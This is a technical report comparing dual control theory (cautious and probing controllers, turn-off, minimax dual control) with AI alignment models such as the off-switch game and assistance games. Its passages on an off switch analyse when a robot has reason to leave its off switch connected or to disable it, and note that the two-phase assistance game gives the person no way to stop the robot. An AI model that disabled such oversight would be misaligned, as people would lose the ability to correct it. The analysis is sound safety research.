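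### How caution can stop the learning

A cautious controller applies small inputs because its estimate of the gain, b̂, is uncertain, and small inputs do little to reduce that uncertainty. If the gain is constant, this only slows learning, unless b̂ is exactly 0, in which case the controller applies no input and learning stops. But a plant's gain can drift as the plant wears, heats up and ages, which makes old measurements less useful.

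In the example above, suppose the gain takes a random step with variance 0.2 after each period. The certainty-equivalent input reduces the variance from 1 to 0.2, and the drift brings it back up to 0.4. The cautious input reduces it only to 0.86, and the drift raises it to 1.06. The variance is now higher than at the start, so if the cautious controller's estimate is still 0.5, its next input is 0.38 instead of 0.4. That input gives even less information about the gain, and the variance rises again, to 1.12, in what control theorists call turn-off.

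How far it goes depends on the estimate. If b̂ stayed at 0.5, the variance would level off at about 3.1, with an input of only 0.15. In general, one cautious input can reduce the variance of this plant's gain by at most b̂²w², however large the variance has become. If the drift adds more than that in each period, the uncertainty grows without limit. At b̂ = 0.4 the most that caution allows is 0.16, less than the drift of 0.2, so the variance never levels off. (These figures, too, come from this reference.)

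In practice the estimate also moves, shifting after the first cautious input by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.37. A shift away from zero makes the controller more active and may end the turn-off, while a shift towards zero makes it even less active. If the estimate reached exactly zero, the input would also be zero, and no later measurement could change the estimate. Ritschel therefore recommends cautious control for plants whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and considers it unsuitable in general for plants that vary over time. He adds that turn-off usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small.

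### What a test input can gain

Complete turn-off can occur without drift. Suppose a plant has no noise and its gain is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The target is again 1. The gain has mean 0 and variance 1, so the cautious formula gives an input of 0 × 1/(0 + 1) = 0, and the output is 0. Either gain would produce this output, so the belief doesn't change and the controller chooses 0 again. The loss is therefore 1 in every period, although the plant could meet the target exactly. The certainty-equivalent law also fails, because it divides by the estimated gain, which is 0.

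An input of 0.1 produces an output of 0.1 or −0.1, which reveals the sign of the gain. The squared error in that period is 0.81 if the gain is +1 and 1.21 if it is −1, or 1.01 on average. The controller then applies +1 or −1 to match the gain, and the error is zero in every later period. Over 100 periods, the expected total squared error is 1.01 instead of 100.

A cautious controller would not apply the test input, because on average it makes the current period slightly worse. The gain comes only in later periods, which a cautious controller leaves out of its calculation. A dual controller with at least two periods left includes them. In this noiseless case, it would prefer the smallest possible non-zero test, because it learns the same thing from any non-zero input.

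Noise gives the test input a size. With noise of variance Q, a small input u still adds u² to the expected cost of the current period. The measurement is now only weak evidence about the sign, and it lowers the expected cost of each later period by about u²/Q. A single small test therefore pays if the number of later periods that benefit from it is greater than Q. A noisier plant needs a longer future to justify the same test. (This reference derived the rule for small inputs, and it ignores what the controller learns after the test.)

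Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a similar case with noise, in which the gain was centred on zero. Their closed-loop controller chose a first input of 2.40 instead of zero. The best first input was 1.67, so the controller probed too hard, but it still achieved most of the available saving.

### When learning has no value

If the optimal controller had no reason to probe, engineers could design the estimator and the control law separately. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse proposed a condition for this in 1974, which Corva (2026) explains in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. A control has no dual effect of second order if past inputs don't affect the covariance of the estimation error. The inputs may move the state, but they can't change how accurately the controller can estimate it. By their theorem, certainty equivalence is optimal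 for the linear-quadratic problem (linear dynamics and a cost quadratic in the state and the input) exactly when the control has no dual effect of second order.

Certainty equivalence is optimal when there is no dual effect, but the converse is false. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in its proof, as Corva and Wang et al. both report, and gave a counterexample in which certainty equivalence is optimal even though the inputs affect the error covariance. They also found a weaker condition that still guarantees certainty equivalence, which requires the error covariance to be independent of the inputs only for a restricted class of control policies.

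Whether there is a dual effect depends on where the unknown quantity enters the plant. In the plant y = bu + noise, the input multiplies the unknown gain b, so the choice of input affects how much the controller learns about b. Another plant, y = u + c + noise, has a known gain but an unknown offset c. If the belief about c has variance p, its variance after one measurement is p/(1 + p), whatever the input. The controller therefore learns just as much by aiming straight for the target w, so u = w − ĉ is optimal, where ĉ is its estimate of c.

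Control can have a dual effect even when the plant has no unknown parameters. In Corva's example, the controller moves an object whose position it can't measure exactly. The variance of the predicted position is 2, and the sensor's noise has variance 1. The variance after the measurement is 2/3, whether the controller leaves the object at 0 or moves it to 2. If the sensor is instead less accurate at a distance, with noise variance 1 + x² at position x, the choice of position affects the quality of the measurement. The variance after the measurement is still 2/3 at 0, but about 1.4 at 2. These figures are approximate because Corva evaluates the noise at the predicted position, which is a standard approximation.

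Wang and colleagues look at expected future cost instead of the error covariance. An input may change the variance without changing the expected cost of later periods, and then it has no value as an experiment. For a cost function J(b̂, p) that is smooth enough, they prove that this holds for all beliefs and inputs exactly when

∂J/∂p − ½ ∂²J/∂b̂² = 0.

When the left-hand side is zero, and under a further condition on how J behaves as p approaches zero, J equals the average cost the controller would expect if it were about to learn the true gain, so its uncertainty adds nothing to its expected future cost. When the left-hand side is not zero, it gives the marginal value of information, which is the reduction in expected future cost per unit of variance removed.

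For V₁ with a target of 1, the expression becomes (b̂² − p)² / (b̂² + p)³ (calculated here). It is never negative, as Good's theorem requires. When p = 1, it equals 1 at b̂ = 0, about 0.29 at b̂ = 0.5 and 0 at b̂ = 1. Information about the gain is therefore most valuable when the estimate is zero, which is also when the cautious controller applies no input.

An approximation of V can give information a negative marginal value, which an exact solution of the Bellman equation cannot do. Wang and colleagues give the example J = b̂² + λp, for which the marginal value of information is λ − 1. If λ is below 1, this value is negative, and a controller that used J to estimate its future costs would avoid informative inputs.

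### Dual laws computed numerically

The standard test case is an integrator, a plant that adds each input, multiplied by a gain, to its present output:

next output = y + bu + noise.

With a fixed k, the feedback rule u = −ky multiplies the output by 1 − bk in each period, where b is the gain. The output shrinks only if bk is between 0 and 2, so a k that works for a positive gain makes the output grow for a negative one. Åström (1987) uses the same plant in *Adaptive Control* to show the limits of robust control, which relies on a fixed controller that tolerates a range of plants.

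Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the dual law for an integrator whose gain is constant but unknown. They reviewed the numerical problems of solving the Bellman equation and introduced a representation that simplifies comparing the dual law with the certainty-equivalent and cautious ones. The problem is small enough to compute because its hyperstate has only three components, y, b̂ and p. If the objective does not penalize inputs, a change of units reduces these to two: the output divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and the estimate divided by its own standard deviation. The second ratio also determines how much caution reduces the input. The cautious input is 80% of the certainty-equivalent one at a ratio of 2 and 20% at a ratio of 0.5 (this reference's derivation).

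In *Dual control of a first‐order system with two possible gains*, Bernhardsson (1989) studied how a plant's stability affects probing. The plant's next output is ay + bu + noise, where a is known and b is one of two possible values. When a is 1, the plant is an integrator, which neither amplifies a disturbance nor lets it die away. Bernhardsson solved the Bellman equation numerically for different values of a. The dual controller does not probe when a is small, and the region of hyperstates in which it does probe grows as the plant becomes more unstable. This is probably because a plant with a small a returns towards zero by itself, so a controller that doesn't know b loses little. If a is greater than 1, an uncorrected deviation grows from one period to the next, and so does the harm from correcting it in the wrong direction.

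These computed laws show what the best controller would do, but not how much it would gain over simpler ones. In one of their two-period cases, Bar-Shalom and Tse divide the expected cost into three parts. The deterministic part, calculated as if the controller's predictions were exact, is lowest at an input of 2.53. As the input grows, the caution part rises and the probing part falls. The total is lowest at 1.33, so caution outweighs probing in this case. They found by simulation that the best input was 1.63.

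The differences in average cost were small in this case: 18.16 for certainty equivalence, 17.35 for the three-part calculation and 17.23 for the best input. A cautious controller, which allowed for its uncertainty but did not anticipate learning, averaged 17.24. When Bar-Shalom and Tse lowered the penalty on inputs, certainty equivalence fell much further behind. Its average cost was 17.18, against 12.50 for the best first input and 12.53 for the cautious controller. In these two cases, most of the extra cost of certainty equivalence came from its lack of caution, and little came from its failure to plan for learning.

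However, a controller with only two periods has little time to use what it learns from the first input. In his master's thesis, *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Cervin (1998) studied an integrator whose gain varies over time, so the controller never finishes learning. He used a small neural network to approximate the solution of the dual control problem, and the resulting controller performed much better than both the certainty-equivalent and the cautious controllers. This fits the calculation above, in which drift causes the cautious controller to lose what it knows.

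### Approximations that still probe

Since exact solutions are rarely available, control engineers use two main kinds of approximation. Implicit methods simplify the Bellman equation and let probing arise from its solution. Explicit methods start with a simpler controller and modify it so that it also probes.

One way to simplify the equation is to look only a short distance ahead. In *Implicit Dual Controller based on Stochastic Integration Rule*, Flídr and Šimandl follow two stages of the recursion and estimate the averages numerically. Their controller shows both caution and probing. Another way is to solve the equation only for hyperstates that are likely to occur. *Approximate Dynamic Programming Strategy for Dual Adaptive Control* describes how to simulate several controllers, collect the hyperstates they visit and solve the equation at those points. A penalty guards against unreliable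 cost estimates between the points. The example is again an integrating process with an unknown gain. If none of the simulated controllers probes, the data may contain few hyperstates in which the controller has learned much, which leaves little from which to estimate the value of learning.

Many explicit methods start from the cautious controller, as Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, explains, and add a term to its cost that reflects the quality of the parameter estimates. The term must depend on the input that the controller is about to choose, since otherwise it could not affect the choice. The form of the term matters too. One option that Ritschel lists rewards the ratio of the old variance to the new one, with a weight ρ. For the plant y = bu + noise this ratio is 1 + pu², and minimising the modified cost gives

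u = b̂w / (b̂² + (1 − ρ)p).

This is the cautious law when ρ = 0 and the certainty-equivalent law when ρ = 1. (Ritschel's formula shifts these values of ρ by one because it omits the variance term of the one-period cost.) Larger weights give larger inputs until the denominator reaches zero and the modified cost has no minimum. But if b̂ = 0 and ρ is below 1, the input is still zero, so the reward has no effect when a test is most needed.

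A penalty on the new variance itself, ρp/(1 + pu²), works better there. At b̂ = 0 and p = 1, with a weight of 4, the cost is lowest at u = 1 and u = −1, and either input makes the controller start learning. (Both results for b̂ = 0 are this reference's calculations.) These two equally good inputs are an example of the multiple minima that Ritschel warns of, and the controller has to choose between them arbitrarily. The designer also has to choose the weight ρ, whereas in the Bellman equation the value of learning follows from the cost of later periods. Other explicit methods keep a controller learning by setting a minimum input or adding a test signal.

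### Planning for the worst case

All of these controllers need a prior belief, and a bad prior can lead them to misjudge how much there is to learn. Minimax dual control does without one. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, sets up a game in which an opponent chooses both the plant and the disturbances so as to make the controller's cost as high as possible. The plant is

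next state = A × (state) + B × (input) + disturbance,

where state and input are lists of n numbers. The matrix A rotates or reflects the state and multiplies its length by a known factor α, and B is either plus or minus the identity matrix. Neither the direction in which A turns the state nor the sign of B is known. The controller pays the squared length of the state at each step, and the opponent pays γ² times the squared length of each disturbance. The number γ limits how strongly disturbances may affect the state.

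Rantzer's explicit solution shows that the cost is finite if and only if γ is at least α + √(1 + α²). This confirms and generalises Glenn Vinnicombe's 2004 conjecture for plants with one state variable. For α = 1 the limit is about 2.41. If the controller knew A and B, it could cancel the previous state at every step, and the limit would be 1 (this reference's comparison). The limit is higher when A and B are unknown because the controller has to learn the plant while controlling it against an opponent.

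The optimal controller compares the evidence from past data with a threshold, 2α²|x|², where |x| is the length of the present state. If the evidence for the best-fitting plant reaches the threshold, the controller treats that plant as the true one and applies the certainty-equivalent input. Otherwise it chooses a random input whose average is a fraction of the certainty-equivalent input, proportional to the evidence. The mean squared length of the random input is still α²|x|², the same as for the certainty-equivalent input. So a lack of evidence makes this controller's input more random without making it smaller, whereas a cautious controller reduces its input. With no evidence, the average is zero and the input is entirely exploratory.

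The solution requires exact measurements of the state, free inputs and a matrix B that is known except for its sign. Rantzer also notes that two inequalities in the proof of the optimal trade-off need further elaboration. *Minimax Dual Control with Finite-Dimensional Information State* treats an integrator whose controller can measure only the size of the output, a problem that arises in aligning antennas. Its policy is simpler and limits the effect of disturbances, but it is not optimal. The designer calculates the size of the feedback gain in advance. The controller learns the sign during operation, forgets it and learns it again.

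Rantzer's controller does not need to relearn, because the plant in his problem never changes. He simulated the plant with 10 and with 100 state variables, and the controller had to make it follow a reference signal. In both simulations, the controller succeeded after almost exactly as many steps as there were state variables, when it had enough data to estimate A in every direction. After that, its estimate of A improved more slowly, because a plant already following the reference produced less new data.

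## Where deferring and probing match, and where they differ

A deferring robot and a probing controller both act partly to get information. The table compares the basic off-switch game with a dual controller learning an unknown gain. The comparison and any uncited analysis below are this report's own.

| | Off-switch game | Dual control |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | The plan's value to the person (U) | The plant's response to inputs (the gain b) |
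| The informative action | Proposing the plan and waiting | An input chosen partly to reveal the gain |
| What it costs | Nothing | Worse control in the current period |
| Who answers | A person who knows U | The plant, by physical law |
| Who acts on the answer | The person, who allows the plan or stops it | The controller, through its later inputs |

### Averaging over what cannot be learned

The two theories match most closely when the agent cannot learn anything more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that such an agent can plan with its average reward. In control theory, this is certainty equivalence in a problem without a dual effect. No action changes the agent's uncertainty, so it loses nothing by treating the average as the truth.

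*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced assistance games, proves a result of this kind. It describes a game with a learning phase, in which the person and the robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. In its example, the two make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only she knows its value. Suppose she makes two staples, and the robot concludes that θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/3. The robot will learn nothing more during deployment, so its best policy is to act as though θ were exactly 1/6, the mean of its belief. It can make 50 of each item or 90 of one, and it makes 90 staples. A wider or narrower belief with the same mean would lead to the same choice.

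Averaging works here, but not for an unknown plant, because the total reward is a sum and the reward function does not affect what happens next. Suppose a plant multiplies its state at every step by a fixed factor that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average factor is 1, but after two steps the state is on average 1.25 times its original value. A controller that used the average factor would wrongly predict no change on average, even if it had no chance to learn. An unknown reward therefore resembles only those control problems in which certainty equivalence is optimal.

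The off switch matters because it adds an informative action. In the example of the papers, the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner wanting the space, which is 0.88 bits of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has one bit). If the robot clears the box or switches itself off, the game ends with the uncertainty unchanged. If it defers to an owner who always chooses well, her decision removes all the uncertainty. Only deferring has a dual effect, so the robot can no longer plan with the average reward alone.

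The theories also agree that, for a given spread of belief, information is worth most when the estimate (of the plan's value in deference, or of the gain in dual control) is zero. The agent then doesn't know which way to act, and could find out from one reliable answer.

### Why an unknown goal produces no caution

A cautious controller applies a smaller input when it is unsure of the gain. One might expect a robot that is unsure of its goal to hold back in the same way, but with a quadratic cost it does not. Suppose the robot can set a quantity u exactly, and the person wants it to equal w. The robot's belief about w has mean ŵ and variance Var(w). The expected cost is

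E(u − w)² = (u − ŵ)² + Var(w).

Since u − w = (u − ŵ) + (ŵ − w), its square is (u − ŵ)² + (ŵ − w)² plus a cross term, which averages to zero because ŵ is the mean of w. The average of (ŵ − w)² is the variance of w, which does not depend on u, so the robot aims at ŵ whether the variance is 0.01 or 100.

When the gain is unknown, by contrast, its variance p adds a term pu² to the cost, and a smaller input u reduces that term. If the target and the estimated gain are both 1 and p is 100, the cautious input is about 0.01.

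With other cost functions, uncertainty about the goal can change the action. Suppose a person wants her room at either 20 or 24 degrees, with equal probability, and the cost is the squared error, multiplied by four if she wants 20. The best setting is then 20.8 degrees instead of the average, 22. If the cost is multiplied by four when she wants 24 instead, the best setting is 23.2. The robot moves towards the preference with the larger weight, which can mean heating the room more. It would choose the same setting if it knew for certain that her cost function was the average of the two.

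A deferring robot holds back from a plan it could carry out, because the person has information that is valuable to it. This resembles caution, but a cautious controller holds back even in its last period, when it has no further use for information.

Holding back also has opposite effects on learning. A controller in turn-off fails to learn because it acts too little, while the robot in the off-switch game learns by asking the human before it goes ahead.

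A robot can have reasons for both caution and deference, because a plan's value depends on its effects as well as on the person's tastes. In the earlier plant, the target is 1 and the gain has an estimate of 0.5 and a variance of 1. A plan's value, U, is the reduction in squared error compared with doing nothing. With one period left, the cautious input is 0.4 and its expected value is 0.2. If a person who knows the gain can veto any input that would make matters worse, proposing 0.4 and waiting for their decision is worth about 0.39. Proposing about 0.71 is better still, worth 0.47 with the veto but only 0.08 without it. The veto removes the harmful cases that made a small input attractive, so a controller that can be stopped has reason to propose bolder plans. If it carried out such a plan without waiting, it would do worse than a cautious controller with no person to consult.

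### What the answer costs

The robot in the off-switch game learns what it needs before it carries out its plan, whereas a dual controller learns from an input only after that input has moved the plant. The robot's single round therefore resembles a control problem with two periods in which performance in the first doesn't count. A controller in that position would apply the largest input it could, because larger inputs measure the gain more accurately. The robot can't improve its information this way, because the quality of the person's answer depends on the person's judgement.

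A robot that faces a rational person should defer however small its doubt, because it loses nothing by asking. This no longer holds if asking involves even a small loss, as in the hotel example. A dual controller likewise stops probing when the expected improvement no longer outweighs the loss from probing, even if it does not yet know the system's gain.

Questions can also fail because people do not answer them. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) models this for surveys that ask people to choose among products. A question with many alternatives might reveal more, but people are less likely to answer it. The system estimates the response rate for each length of question, multiplies it by the information expected from an answer, and asks the question for which the result is highest.

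In a simulated survey with seven products and 100 rounds of questions, random questions left a squared error of 0.0130 in the estimated preferences. Choosing questions only for their expected information raised the error to 0.0152, while also allowing for unanswered questions reduced it to 0.0119. Expected information is a poor guide to which question to ask if it leaves out how people will respond to being asked.

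Fukuda and Inoue call this sequence of questions "analogous" to dual control. The analogy covers only the learning half of the problem, because their system has nothing to control while it asks. The system loses a round if nobody answers a question, but it never has to give up performance elsewhere to ask a better one.

### A person can choose what to reveal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a random switch-off to represent a person who is an ordinary part of the environment. The robot has no reason to defer to a random switch-off because it is unrelated to the plan's value, not because it comes from the environment. An automatic cut-out that tripped exactly when a plan was harmful would also be part of the environment, but in the one-round game the robot would have the same reason to leave it connected as to leave a rational person in charge.

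It does matter once she can choose an action for what it will teach the robot. In the learning phase of the game with paperclips and staples, the person can make two items, either two of one kind or one of each. Suppose her θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes what she likes best, two staples, the robot concludes that θ is somewhere below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in the first phase and gains 4.1 in the second.

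In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Two staples followed by the robot's 90 are worth 92(1 − θ) to her, and one of each followed by the robot's 50 of each is worth 51. These values are equal at the lower limit, where θ is 41/92. A person who considered only her own two items would make one of each only if θ were exactly one half.

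Like a dual controller, the human accepts a small loss now so that later decisions will be better informed, but she already has the information, and the robot makes the later decisions. The plant in a dual control problem, by contrast, responds to an input in the same way whether or not its response helps the controller.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the value of teaching in a simulated navigation task. A person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the task, and the robot then collects reward on its own. The researchers generated 500 reward functions and compared expert demonstrations, which go straight to the best location and stay there, with instructive ones, which also visit other good places. The robot did better after the instructive demonstrations on all three of their measures. An algorithm played the person, so the experiment shows how much teaching could help,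 but not whether people would teach this way.

The benefit of teaching depends on how the robot interprets the person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how close to optimal the robot expected that behaviour to be, and the robot did best with an intermediate assumption. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the person, and one that expected perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many reward functions that would have led to the same path.

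A more elaborate code between the person and the robot can fail completely. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), studies a robot that helps a person who is still finding out which of several options is best. If she uses her actions purely as messages, the pair can learn as fast as possible. But if the robot decodes the messages by a different rule from the one she used, their performance can be arbitrarily bad. A controller can also misread its plant if its model is wrong, but the person and the robot can fail even when each follows a sensible rule, because the two rules may not match.

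### Who acts on the answer

A dual controller uses what it has learned to choose its next input, whereas in the off-switch game the person's decision takes effect directly. If she is rational, the result is the same as if the robot had learned whether U was positive and then chosen for itself. Good's theorem can therefore be used to argue for deferring, although Good's agent makes its own choice.

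If she makes mistakes, it matters who has the final say, as Neth's hotel example showed. A later calculation treats the value of learning from her answer and the effect of yielding to it separately.

On this point, the two-phase assistance game resembles dual control. After the learning phase, the robot applies its estimate of θ without the person's supervision. It may have learned a great deal from her, but the model includes no way for her to stop it. The argument for leaving an off switch connected therefore does not automatically apply to every robot that learns from people.

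The closest engineering counterpart to yielding is probably a safety interlock, which shuts a machine down whatever its controller has estimated. Engineers install an interlock as a separate constraint and don't expect it to help the controller. "The Off-Switch Game" tries to show that a robot would keep such a device connected because doing so serves the robot's own objective.

### The charge of reinvention

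These similarities suggest that research on off switches may have reinvented dual control without acknowledging it. The reference lists support part of this. The off-switch paper lists 13 works, none on dual or adaptive control. It cites earlier research on corrigibility, on digital assistants that infer a user's goal, and on incentives within organisations. It compares its main argument to a theorem but cites neither Good nor Savage for it.

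The paper on assistance games by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cites 26 works, again none on dual or adaptive control, but it draws on other work in control theory. It opens with a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. One of its main results relies on a method for coordinating agents who have different information, which Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in a leading control journal in 2013.

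Hadfield-Menell's dissertation has a much longer bibliography, with 181 entries, but it does not cite Feldbaum, Åström or Bar-Shalom. It does cite a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman on when a linear control system is optimal, Edward Sondik's 1971 thesis on controlling partially observable processes, and a 2012 paper on Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning. The 2012 paper covers a later form of an idea that Klenske and Hennig trace back to Feldbaum. They say he coined the term "dual control" for what machine learning researchers now call Bayesian reinforcement learning.

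*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper, argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment. Perrier writes that the direct application of optimal control theory in alignment research is "often implicit or absent", and that many safety methods therefore lack formal guarantees outside the conditions in which researchers tested them. Perrier is objecting to a lack of rigour, and does not accuse anyone of reinventing earlier work or failing to credit it. The paper cites the assistance game, the work on corrigibility and a textbook on adaptive control by Åström and Wittenmark, but does not mention Feldbaum or the off-switch game in its main text or reference list.

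Perrier's remedy is an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from computer hardware up to social institutions, that specifies what can be measured and controlled at each layer. One worked example connects the training of a model to its later behaviour. A controller adjusts the model's parameters, and a filter estimates them from a noisy measure of the output. The two can be designed separately without loss because the example assumes that the controller knows how its inputs change the parameters and how the parameters affect the output. The inputs do not alter the accuracy of the estimate, so the controller has no reason to probe. The example therefore does not address Feldbaum's problem, in which the controller must learn about the system while controlling it.

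Perrier comes closer to dual control by suggesting that adaptive control and estimation could make better use of scarce human feedback. The paper also discusses the objection that formal control requires a precise objective, while attempts to state human values precisely tend to leave loopholes. Perrier replies that robust and game-theoretic methods can account for attempts to exploit a flawed objective. The off-switch game addresses the same objection by making the objective itself uncertain.

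Other researchers have made the connection to dual control explicitly. The control researchers Fukuda and Inoue cite Feldbaum's 1960 articles in their study of survey questions, and *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) applies dual control to a robot's uncertainty about a human. Klenske and Hennig suggest why others might miss the connection. They write that researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning know the methods Bar-Shalom, Tse and their colleagues developed in the 1970s, but that this work "has not found widespread attention".

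A missing citation is weaker evidence of reinvention than a duplicated result. Dual control already had the main ideas needed to analyse a robot that learns by acting, including the belief state, the trade-off between immediate performance and information, and the case where learning has no value. It also had a problem similar to that of an unknown goal, since the unknown offset c in the plant y = u + c + noise affects the cost exactly as an unknown target would. But a controller can learn the offset from the plant's output, which it cannot do with a person's preferences.

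The standard control problems also take the objective as given. In the version that Klenske and Hennig study, the designer supplies the target and the penalties, and only the plant's dynamics are unknown. These problems contain no second agent who knows the objective, can teach it, and can overrule the controller, so the controller never has to decide whether to leave an off switch connected. The off-switch game is about that decision. The theorem that settles it when the person is rational comes from the study of free information, where nobody has to probe.

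## Assistance over many steps as Bayesian adaptive control

The off-switch game ends after one proposal and one answer. An assistance game is closer to dual control because it can run for many rounds, and the robot has to help while it is still finding out what the person wants.

### The game and its belief state

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game with a set of world states, sets of actions for the person and the robot, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. The reward function R(s, h, a; θ) gives the reward in state s when the person takes action h and the robot takes action a. The game also has a prior distribution over the initial state and θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

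At the start, the person learns θ and the robot does not. In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot bases its choices on the states and actions it has seen. It always aims to maximize the person's reward, so if it watches her make coffee every morning, it learns that she wants coffee but does not start wanting coffee for itself.

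When two agents each have private information, finding their best joint plan is usually extremely hard, because each has to reason about what the other may have seen. In an assistance game only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to simplify the problem. They imagine a single coordinator who plans for both players and sees everything that both of them see, but not θ. In each round the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The person then applies the rule to her own θ.

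The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts on a system whose state it cannot fully see. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step brings a reward and an observation that may carry information about the hidden part. Here the hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the observation is what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the world state and the robot's belief about θ, which contains everything in the history that still matters.

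The world state and the belief together are Feldbaum's hyperstate, with θ in place of the unknown gain. The match is closest if the person follows a fixed and known policy, π(h | s, θ), which gives the probability that she does h in state s when she wants θ. Let b(θ) be the robot's belief. After she does h, Bayes' rule gives

b_h(θ) = π(h | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ π(h | s, θ′) b(θ′),

and the Bellman equation, with rewards to maximise instead of costs to minimise, is

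V(s, b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_h π(h | s, θ) [ R(s, h, a; θ) + γ E V(s′, b_h) ],

where s′ is the next state. (This reference wrote both formulas out from the definitions.) Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit Shah and colleagues with showing in 2020 that finding the robot's best response to a fixed human policy amounts to solving a single-agent POMDP.

The robot's action a does not appear in the formula for b_h. If both players move at once, the robot, unlike a controller that faces an unknown gain, cannot change what it learns from the owner's current move. It can only change the state in which she makes her next one. For example, if the robot builds a wall, the owner can then show that she wanted it lower. If her choices depended only on θ and not on the state, the robot's actions would have no dual effect and it would have no reason to probe.

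### A person who teaches

In the earlier game with paperclips and staples, a person who only slightly prefers one kind does best to teach the robot by making one of each. How much this is worth overall depends on how often her preference is that slight. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a person who considers only her own two items gets 69 on average from both phases, and a person who teaches gets 69.27. If the robot knew θ exactly, the average would be 69.28. Teaching therefore adds little in this game, but it achieves about 98% of what complete information would add. The robot only has to know which of its three production plans is best, and the person has three actions with which to tell it. (These averages are this reference's own.)

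Teaching also works here on a robot that does not expect it. Suppose the robot assumes the person acts as an expert who simply makes what she likes best. An expert makes one of each only if θ is exactly one half, so when the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is one half. This conclusion is usually wrong, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which is what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that a person's best response to a robot that expects an expert may be not to act like one. They advise designers to expect experienced users to do this.

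For their navigation task, they needed a way to compute good demonstrations. Their algorithm picks the path with the highest value of

(reward along the path) − η × (squared mismatch).

The mismatch is between the features of the path, such as how often it visits each kind of place, and the average features the robot would expect from someone with her preferences. The weight η sets how much reward she gives up to be understood. Explicit dual control has the same structure, except that here the person gives up reward to provide the information and the robot receives it. On two of the three measures, the benefit of teaching was larger with three reward features than with ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller problem is easier to teach.

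The coordinator is only a calculating device. Using its plan directly would require someone to program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". The POMDP therefore gives the best result a perfectly coordinated pair could achieve, but does not show how a person and a robot would arrive at the same plan.

### Making the calculation feasible

The coordinator has to consider every rule it could give the person. If she has three possible actions and might want any of six things, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. If the robot also has three actions, the coordinator has 3 × 729 = 2,187 combinations to compare at each step.

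Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching through the rules. During planning, an algorithm can fix the robot's plan, including how the robot would respond to each thing the person might do. She knows θ, so for a given plan her best action follows directly from the values of those responses. The value of a robot plan in state s, when she wants θ, is then

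R(s; θ) + γ max_h Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, h, a) × (value at s′ of the robot's response to h),

where P(s′ | s, h, a) is the probability of reaching s′. The algorithm performs this calculation separately for each θ and compares only the robot's three actions. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

In the test problem, a person and a robot prepare ingredients one unit at a time, and only the person knows which recipe she wants. Both receive a reward of 1 if they complete that recipe and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and the modified one 0.11 seconds, roughly 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the modified one solved a problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, and the standard method had not finished after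 two hours.

The new calculation can also drop the assumption that the person always chooses her best action. The planner can replace the maximum over h with an average, weighted by how likely she is to choose each action given its value to her. This covers the noisily rational person in the off-switch game. Her choices still take account of how the robot will respond, so she can still teach it, though imperfectly.

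One solution illustrates teaching when both players act in every round. A sandwich needs one unit of meat and two of bread, and a soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. Suppose the person acts as though she were cooking alone. If she wants soup, she picks her first ingredient at random from the three, and if she wants a sandwich, she begins with meat or bread. Tomatoes would show that she wants soup, but the robot has only a one in six chance of seeing them. If she begins with meat or bread, the robot's probability that she wants a sandwich rises from 0.5 to just 0.6 (this reference's arithmetic), and the robot may go on to spoil the meal.

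In the solution to the assistance game, the person prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would be wasteful if she were alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich. Either way, the meal then needs two more units, and she and the robot prepare one each. In the problems Malik and colleagues compared, pairs that followed this kind of solution always completed the right recipe, while pairs in which the person acted as though alone failed up to half the time.

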